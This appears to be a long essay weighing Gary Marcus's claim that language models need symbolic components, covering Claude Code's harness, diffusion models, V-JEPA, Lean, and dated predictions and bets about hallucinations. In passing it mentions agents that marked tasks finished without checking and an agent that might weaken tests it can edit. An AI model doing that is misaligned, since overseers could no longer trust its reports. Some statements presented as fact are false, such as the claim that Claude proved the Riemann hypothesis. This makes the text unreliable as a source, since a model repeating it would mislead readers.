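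The 3,167-line function that he describes as the kernel of the system does much more ordinary work. Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself* gives one programmer's list of its jobs: running the agent's loop, responding when a user presses "stop", limiting the rate of requests, handling authentication, loading plugins, and several similar tasks. Nearly every large program contains rules of this kind. They don't represent facts about the world or check whether the model's statements are true. The programmer thought the function should have been eight to ten modules, so its 486 branch points may be evidence of untidy code more than of a return to classical AI.

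Other parts of the harness fit Marcus's description better. AI Central's *Anthropic Goes Open Source* describes a coordinator that divides a request into tasks, gives them to sub-agents with their own tools and permissions, and runs quality checks on their results. A layered memory keeps short pointers loaded at all times and fetches detailed project knowledge when the agent needs it. This memory is an explicit record that software can update, one of the things Marcus says language models lack. But the language model determines much of what goes into the memory, and any mistakes the agent records there would persist.

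Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) cites a study from universities in Abu Dhabi and London that estimated 98.4% of Claude Code's leaked code is infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request, the program carries it out, and the model continues. The column compares this with the expert systems of the 1980s, which stored a specialist's knowledge as rules. In Claude Code, the model supplies the specialist knowledge, while the harness handles permissions, tools and memory but contains no knowledge of the subject. This is nearly the reverse of an architecture that stores facts explicitly and uses a network to help apply them.

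Marcus's definition of symbolic AI is also broad enough to make every chatbot neurosymbolic. In a November interview reported by Infobae, he said that symbolic AI "is, in reality, computer programming", and a conventional program samples every chatbot's tokens. A reader commented under Marcus's own essay that OpenAI was already using simple text matching to filter GPT-3's output. If such a filter counts, the systems that Marcus criticised for lacking symbols had some too. Belle and Marcus call the field a "broad church" with many possible designs, so a looser definition isn't simply a mistake. But the looser the definition, the less a neurosymbolic system's success supports Marcus's original claim.

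Researchers can test how much a harness contributes by holding it fixed and changing the model. SWE-bench, a test of how well models repair real software bugs, has a leaderboard that uses the same harness of roughly 100 lines of Python for every model. On it, GPT-4o (2024) repaired about 22% of the bugs and Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) about 74%. The harness can't explain this gain, though some of it may come from training on the bugs, which are public. The result supports the optimists' view that most progress comes from better models.

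It doesn't show that the models could do without tools. Even the small harness lets a model run its code and read the error messages, which gives it feedback on what the code does. The columnist in Infobae, who builds such systems for companies, remembers models that marked a task as finished without checking anything. A harness can keep a task open until the tests pass. Unlike a limit on the rate of requests, that rule bears on truth, because it makes the claim "the program works" depend partly on whether the program works. How well the rule works depends on the tests, which an agent may be able to weaken if it can edit them.

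Marcus also accuses the companies of hiding their use of conventional software. In the interview, he said that everyone now uses it "but nobody wants to admit it". He thinks they would rather tell investors a simple story about scale. Infobae notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, data and the amount of training. But the industry has openly called the design of these systems "harness engineering" since that same month, which weakens his accusation of secrecy.

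### Designs that replace next-token prediction

Some researchers have changed how the network itself produces answers. One alternative, the diffusion language model, starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds. In each round, the network predicts all the missing tokens at once, keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities and blanks out the rest. It can therefore use words on both sides of a gap and doesn't have to write from left to right.

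In 2025, Shen Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model that performed about as well as Llama 3 of the same size on many tests. They also gave models a line of a well-known Chinese poem and asked for either the next line or the previous one. GPT-4o got the next line right 83% of the time and the previous line 34% of the time. LLaDA got the next line right about 50% of the time and the previous line about 45% of the time. This is good evidence that left-to-right prediction causes part of the reversal curse.

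LLaDA still learns to fill gaps in text with the words the writers used, including their mistakes. Kalai and colleagues' bound would therefore also apply to a diffusion model that matched its training text. Replacing next-token prediction can remove errors caused by the order of generation, but errors caused by imitating text would remain.

LeCun proposes a larger change, in which systems learn a world model mainly from video and other sensory data. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company for this work. His design, the joint embedding predictive architecture, converts what it observes into an internal representation and predicts the representation of what comes next, rather than every pixel of the next image or every word of the next sentence. For instance, a system filming a road should predict where the cars will be, but not how each leaf will move.

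Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. For each task, the system receives a picture of the goal, generates many possible sequences of movements, predicts the result of each, and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The robot makes the first movement, and the system repeats the process with a new camera image. In laboratories that were not in the training data, robots picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down in the right place 65–80% of the time.

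In December 2025, LeCun and his colleagues reported a more direct comparison of his approach with token prediction. Their model, VL-JEPA, responds to images and video by predicting a representation of the answer's meaning. It outperformed a token-predicting model trained on the same data with the same vision network, despite having half as many trainable parameters. This suggests that predicting exact words wastes some of a model's capacity. The tests mostly involved recognising and describing what was visible, so we can't tell from them whether such a system would invent fewer facts about people or books.

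A robot can correct its predictions as it acts, because its camera shows whether the cup ended up where the system predicted. This helps with visible facts, but no amount of video of Canberra's streets would show that the city is Australia's capital, a fact about law and government that people record in words.

A smaller project tested how well a symbolic system can do without a neural network. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built AlexNot for ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change and must infer the rule. AlexNot searches for a short program that reproduces the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles for $0.000035 each. When the researchers combined it with the previous year's best neural system, the combination scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard,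 better than either alone. The result supports Marcus's view that symbolic and neural methods have different strengths, but the puzzles supply all the information a solver needs, so they don't test factual knowledge.

### What would count as a new architecture

In a 2026 talk, summarised in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, Marcus said that AI still needs better ways to build world models, reason about time and space, and derive structured representations from raw data. He expected this to take at least a decade. His claim that AI needs a different architecture therefore has a modest version, that language models need conventional software around them, and an ambitious one, that they need an explicit, updatable model of the world. Developers have largely accepted the modest version, but none of the systems described above tests the ambitious one.

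What a new component can do matters more for tracking truth than whether adding it counts as an "architectural" change. The table compares the designs on two features relevant to Marcus's argument.

| Design | Can something outside the network reject an answer? | Does it have an explicit store of facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering | No | No |
| Web search | Usually not | Yes, but mostly as ordinary text |
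| Lean | Yes, if the proof is invalid | Yes, for mathematics |
| Claude Code | Yes, if the developer requires tests | Partly, in files and notes |
| Diffusion language model | No | No |
| V-JEPA 2 | No, but the camera shows the result | No |
| Marcus's proposal | Yes, if the answer contradicts a record | Yes |

Lean does far more than diffusion to stop false statements, even though it changes the network less. A system could track the truth with an ordinary next-token predictor if a component with access to the facts could block the predictor's errors. Suppose a chatbot could make a claim about a person's birthplace or profession only when a program found the same claim in a maintained database. It could not call Harry Shearer British, whatever names the network represented as similar to his.

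Such a system would be more reliable, but it would also block true claims that its database doesn't contain. If a model drafts 80 true claims and 20 false ones, and the database contains half of the true claims and none of the false ones, the program releases 40 true claims and blocks the other 40 along with the 20 false ones. Mathlib avoids much of this loss because Lean can derive new theorems from old ones. A database of birthplaces can't be used to derive the birthplace of someone it doesn't list, so people would have to keep adding records or let the model answer some questions without a check.

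## Predictions, bets and proposed tests

Marcus and several optimists have made dated predictions about whether language models would become reliable. Judging both sides by the same rule means comparing exactly what each person wrote, and when, with what had happened by December 2026.

A correct prediction supports a theory only if the rival theory made the result less likely. Suppose a sceptic is 99% sure that next year's models will still hallucinate, and an optimist is 95% sure. If the models do hallucinate, the odds on the sceptic's theory should rise by a factor of only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Suppose instead that the optimist was 70% sure someone would solve the problem by then, while the sceptic put the chance at 2%. If nobody solves it, the odds on the sceptic's theory should rise by a factor of 0.98/0.30, or about 3.3. This invented example shows why the failure of one bold prediction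 can be stronger evidence than many correct predictions that both sides expected.

### Marcus on GPT-4 and GPT-5

On Christmas Day 2022, Marcus, in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*, guaranteed that the new model would blow people's minds. He also made seven "dark predictions". The first six were that GPT-4 would:

- make many stupid errors that were hard to anticipate;
- reason unreliably about the physical, psychological and mathematical world, although it would solve many specific items from earlier tests;
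- hallucinate often, and do so easily when provoked;
- produce output that other programs could not reliably use;
- fall short of AGI;
- fail to follow human values reliably, including truthfulness.

The seventh was that scaling would help only up to a point. He expected the field to turn within a decade to combining language models with other techniques, and trustworthy AGI to come from systems with explicit knowledge and tools for reasoning.

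The first six predictions were broadly right about GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. OpenAI later published figures on the fourth. In August 2024 the company reported that a 2023 version of GPT-4 had followed complicated output formats less than 40% of the time. Training raised this to 93% in a newer model, and adding a conventional program that used symbolic rules to block any token that would break the format raised it to 100%. A correctly formatted record can still contain false information, such as the wrong birthplace.

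Before GPT-5 came out, Marcus republished the essay with "GPT-4" changed to "GPT-5" and a few lines trimmed. Most of it still applied. GPT-5 still hallucinated often when it answered from memory, although with web search its responses were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. A weakness of the predictions was that Marcus gave no number for "common" or "significant", so they could come true whether or not the rate of factual errors fell fivefold.

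### The lists for 2024 and 2025

Marcus also made seven predictions for 2024. Two were that the year would bring no massive advance and no robust solution to hallucinations, and the other five concerned competition, prices, adoption and profits. At the end of the year, he judged all seven to be "pretty much right on the money", with a possible qualification for o3. A critic who reviewed the predictions at Marcus's request gave him 3.25 out of 7.

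Marcus and the critic agreed about hallucinations. Their main technical disagreement was over whether there had been a massive advance, because Marcus had named GPT-5 as the test and OpenAI had not released it. The critic thought the first reasoning models, o1 and o3, were a massive advance whatever OpenAI called them. Marcus replied that many people had expected GPT-5 soon and that he deserved credit for saying otherwise.

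Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025 and marked 17 as high confidence. In three of these, he predicted that unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors would "continue to haunt generative AI". By his own count, he got 16 of the 17 right. This is a good record, but many of the 17 were safe predictions, such as that copyright lawsuits would continue and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce within the year. He has also admitted that he was "flat out wrong about investors", who kept funding OpenAI at valuations he had doubted it could reach.

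One of the 17 predictions was more specific. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of ten listed tasks by the end of 2025. In *2025 in AI predictions*, an independent review, Taylor scored this as correct and thought that AI could perhaps pass the reading-comprehension task. Taylor found that most forecasts about 2025 had overestimated progress, but noted a selection effect, because people who expect dramatic progress soon are more likely to make notable near-term predictions.

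A later claim by Marcus makes the record harder to interpret. In November 2026, according to Infobae, he told an interviewer that companies had been surrounding their models with conventional programming since late 2023. If that is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, many of the chatbots that hallucinated in 2024 and 2025 were neurosymbolic, and their errors are evidence against hybrids as well as scaling. If a neurosymbolic system also needs an explicit store of facts, those chatbots don't qualify, but Claude Code may not either.

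That month, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) restated his warning about reliability. He acknowledged an argument that models were improving, but replied that they might not improve fast enough to justify the trillions companies were investing. That could be true even if scaling and feedback eventually made the models reliable.

### The dates optimists gave

Some optimistic forecasts were too vague to be proven wrong. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, quoted in Fortune (2023), was optimistic that "over time" developers could teach models to distinguish fact from fiction, but he gave no date or standard of success. Crovitz, in *AI gets accurate*, predicted that in 2024 models would "begin to stop" making things up, which almost any improvement would satisfy. Crovitz also had a commercial interest, since his company, NewsGuard, licensed its ratings of news sources to Microsoft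 for use in a chatbot.

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against him. According to Crovitz, Marcus then reported that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" to mean that a model still erred 20% of the time.

Suleyman's prediction was wrong in the ordinary sense of its words. In September 2025, OpenAI still described hallucinations as persisting "even in state-of-the-art systems". Whether the prediction was right under the 20% definition depends on the test. With web search, GPT-4o met that standard on SimpleQA, but the later Claude Opus 4.5 missed it on HalluHard. A bet on these terms would have needed to specify the questions and whether the model could use a search engine.

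Raza Habib, a co-founder of the AI company Humanloop, told a conference on 16 April 2024 that hallucinations would be solvable "within a year" (Royle, 2024, *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*). He argued that models are well calibrated before developers train them on human preferences, so developers needed only to preserve that calibration. Exactly a year later, OpenAI released o3, which gave wrong answers about public figures roughly twice as often as its predecessor o1. Habib was wrong about the date, but later experiments supported part of his reasoning, because researchers reduced errors by training models to use confidence signals they already had.

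Forecasters on the website Metaculus made a similar mistake. *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023) compared a future OpenAI model with the original GPT-4 and set a deadline of 30 June 2025. The community forecast was 80% at one point, when 47 people had taken part. It ended at 10%, and the question resolved as "No". The community earned a score of −85.7, about what someone would get for giving "No" a constant probability of 28%, so on average these forecasters had leaned strongly towards "Yes". This is better evidence against optimism than Habib's forecast, because it doesn't depend on picking out one person who turned out to be wrong.

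The largest bets were about AGI. In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) report that supporters raised the pool to $500,000 but that Musk didn't reply. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* describes an investor's offer to raise the stakes on that claim to $10 million. Musk's guess was wrong on any ordinary reading, but this is little evidence about truth tracking, since a system could fall short of AGI and still be very reliable about facts.

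Forecasts about mathematics show how much the deadline matters. *2025 in AI predictions* records a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. A foundation had offered a million dollars for solving each of these seven famous problems. The forecast was false, but Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, less than 11 months after the deadline. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. Their estimate was about nine years too late.

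### The retest on GPT-4

In March 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, a reader of Alexander's posts tested it on 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. GPT-4 answered all 15 correctly.

Davis based his objection to Alexander's earlier retest on chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation here. A model with an 80% probability of answering each question correctly would get all 15 right less than 4% of the time. But 15 questions are too few to establish that the errors had gone.

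A more serious objection is that the published questions might have been in GPT-4's training data. Marcus has warned against testing models with well-known examples for this reason. Another reader changed the details of a couple of the questions and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Others pointed out that web pages discussing the questions mostly printed GPT-3's wrong answers, so a model that copied those pages would have repeated the mistakes. Neither point rules out that OpenAI wrote training examples based on its critics' questions, and the company has not published GPT-4's training data.

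The result fits both theories, even if GPT-4 solved the problems without help from its training data. Alexander expected larger models to fix the old failures, and Marcus had predicted that GPT-4 would solve many items from earlier tests but still make mistakes on longer and more complex ones. Critics soon found new failures. When one user asked for the third letter of the third word of the question, GPT-4 identified the third word as "third" instead of "the".

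Marcus had also offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he agreed that they could. The bet would have tested whether GPT-4 was perfect, and neither man believed it was.

### Odds on a paradigm shift

In June 2022, Alexander published five forecasts with probabilities. The last three concern the first system that most people agree is AGI.

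| Forecast | Probability | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model based on deep learning will be significantly better than the best of 2022, by Marcus's admission | 97% | Correct |
| Before 2030, such a model will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps beating a ten-year-old | 66% | Unresolved, but close |
| AGI will be an important descendant of the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Unresolved |
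| The same, without a paradigm shift towards deliberately adding neurosymbolic systems of Marcus's kind | 66% | Unresolved |
| The same, without any further paradigm shift beyond the bare minimum | 40% | Unresolved |

The second forecast is hard to score because it does not specify a number for "few". On trick questions like the one about walking to the car wash, the best model rarely made mistakes and the worst failed more than a third of the time, but the researchers did not test ten-year-olds on the same questions.

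In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus put the probability that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90% and the probability that symbol manipulation will be part of the solution at 80%. He compared these with 60% and 34% for Alexander, which he got by subtracting Alexander's last two probabilities from 100%.

Each of Alexander's last three forecasts includes the one before it, so subtracting one from the next blurs some differences. His numbers imply a 40% chance of AGI from deep learning with no further shift, 26% from deep learning with some other shift, 24% from deep learning with a neurosymbolic shift, and 10% for AGI that does not descend from this kind of deep learning. So he gave Marcus's preferred kind of hybrid a probability of 24%, plus whatever share of the last 10% also involved symbols.

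Marcus largely agreed with the first forecast and accepted the last two as bets, but he objected to the wording of the second and third. He argued that a "deep-learning-based" model might be a hybrid in which deep learning was one of a dozen mechanisms. He also found "descendant" unclear, because if the first AGI were half language model and half Cyc, a long-running project to write down common sense as explicit rules, both sides could claim that it descended from their approach.

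The term "paradigm shift" is just as flexible. Marcus said he would count a change from simply enlarging models to using them as components of a larger system that can read and write a memory of symbolic propositions. Claude Code reads and writes notes in files, so Marcus could argue that the shift has already happened. Alexander's last forecast allowed additions that let a model do more than handle short strings of text, such as sensors and "actuators", the parts through which a system acts. Alexander could argue that a file-editing tool is an actuator and that no shift has happened.

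Alexander also said that the "brain" of the AGI in his last forecast would differ from 2022's systems no more than those differed from the systems of 2015. The transformer dates from 2017, so a change as large as its invention might not count as a paradigm shift for Alexander, while a memory of editable propositions would count as one for Marcus. Their 40% and 10% are therefore probabilities of different events. A reader of Marcus's essay also asked whether "Memorizing Transformers" was already a paradigm shift. That paper, published three months before the exchange, describes a design with an explicit external memory.

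Marcus supported his odds by citing BIG-bench, a collection of tests by 442 authors. The paper called for "new approaches, rather than scale alone". A few months later, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues selected 23 of its tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater. When they prompted OpenAI's Codex model to write out its reasoning before answering, it beat the average rater on 17 of them. BIG-bench was right that scale alone had not been enough for those tasks, but the new approach that worked on many of them was a different prompt.

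### Tests that might settle the dispute

In 2022, Aaronson asked Marcus to name tasks that GPT-3 did badly and that GPT-10 would also do badly if nobody added new ideas. Marcus replied that he would post a video admitting he was wrong if GPT-10 were just a bigger GPT-3, with "no extra bells and whistles", and could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters.

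This test isolates the effect of scale because only the model's size can change. But leading companies no longer improve their models through size alone. If a 2026 model passed the test, Marcus could attribute the success to reasoning training or tools, and he might be right. The test also concerns comprehension more than truth. The novel supplies everything the model needs to know, so a model could pass and still invent facts about a real person.

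In 2023 a reader of the GPT-4 retest suggested that Marcus write new prompts that would make GPT-4 look foolish and that would mostly do the same to GPT-5. This would be a better test than collecting failures afterwards, because he would have to make his prediction before the new model appeared. He would need to keep the prompts secret so that nobody could train a model on them. If GPT-5 still failed, that would be evidence that scale, feedback and any tools the developer had added were not enough together to fix the problem. If it succeeded, the test wouldn't show which of them was responsible.

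In 2023, Jessica Taylor, who compiled the 2025 review, made a related prediction about asking a model to write a sequence of 20 words in which certain words appeared two or three times in a row. She thought that by 2025 a model might solve that exact prompt but would probably still fail on something similar that people find easy. She later judged the prediction wrong and said she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models. Varying the prompt helps to separate a general skill from a memorised answer, so her result counts against the view that every fix works only on the specific failure it targets. But a model can't check a stranger's biography the way it can check the number of words in its own output.

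Another forum user asked what experiment could settle the argument between Marcus and Hinton over confabulation. One reply focused on monitoring, arguing that a person can check their memory before mentioning Henrietta, whereas GPT-4 couldn't try out an answer privately before giving it. The reply suggested requiring the third word of a response to start with a particular letter, since a model that can't revise its draft might choose two opening words that no suitable third word can follow.

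Reasoning models can now write drafts before they answer, so this should be easier for them. Success would show that a model can revise a draft to fit a rule it has been given. To test Hinton's comparison with human memory, researchers would need to check whether the model also rejects false claims about the world, and whether it does so because it has no information to support them.

The most detailed test with a deadline is a bet that Marcus made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage bet that AI would be able to perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he loses, he will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus will give $2,000 to one Brundage chooses. Odds of 10 to 1 make sense for someone at least 91% confident. However, both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the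 result only decides who picks the charities.

Several of the tasks concern truth. The AI must summarise an unfamiliar film without making anything up, write legal briefs without inventing cases, and write short biographies without obvious hallucinations. Another task is to convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check. In one suggested version, the AI would have to succeed on all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas of mathematics. After the large formalisation projects of 2026, this task looks achievable, although the judges have not ruled on it.

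The bet is more about when AI will have these abilities than which architecture will provide them. It allows any design, and each task can use up to about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A language model that looked up every claim in a database could help Brundage win the bet while supporting Marcus's view of what AI needs.

The biography task comes closest to the original dispute, but the word "obvious" weakens it as a test. Most readers would not see ChatGPT's claim that Marcus kept a chicken called Henrietta as an obvious error. The judges will also have broad discretion, and the bet doesn't specify how many biographies they should read or how thoroughly they should check them.
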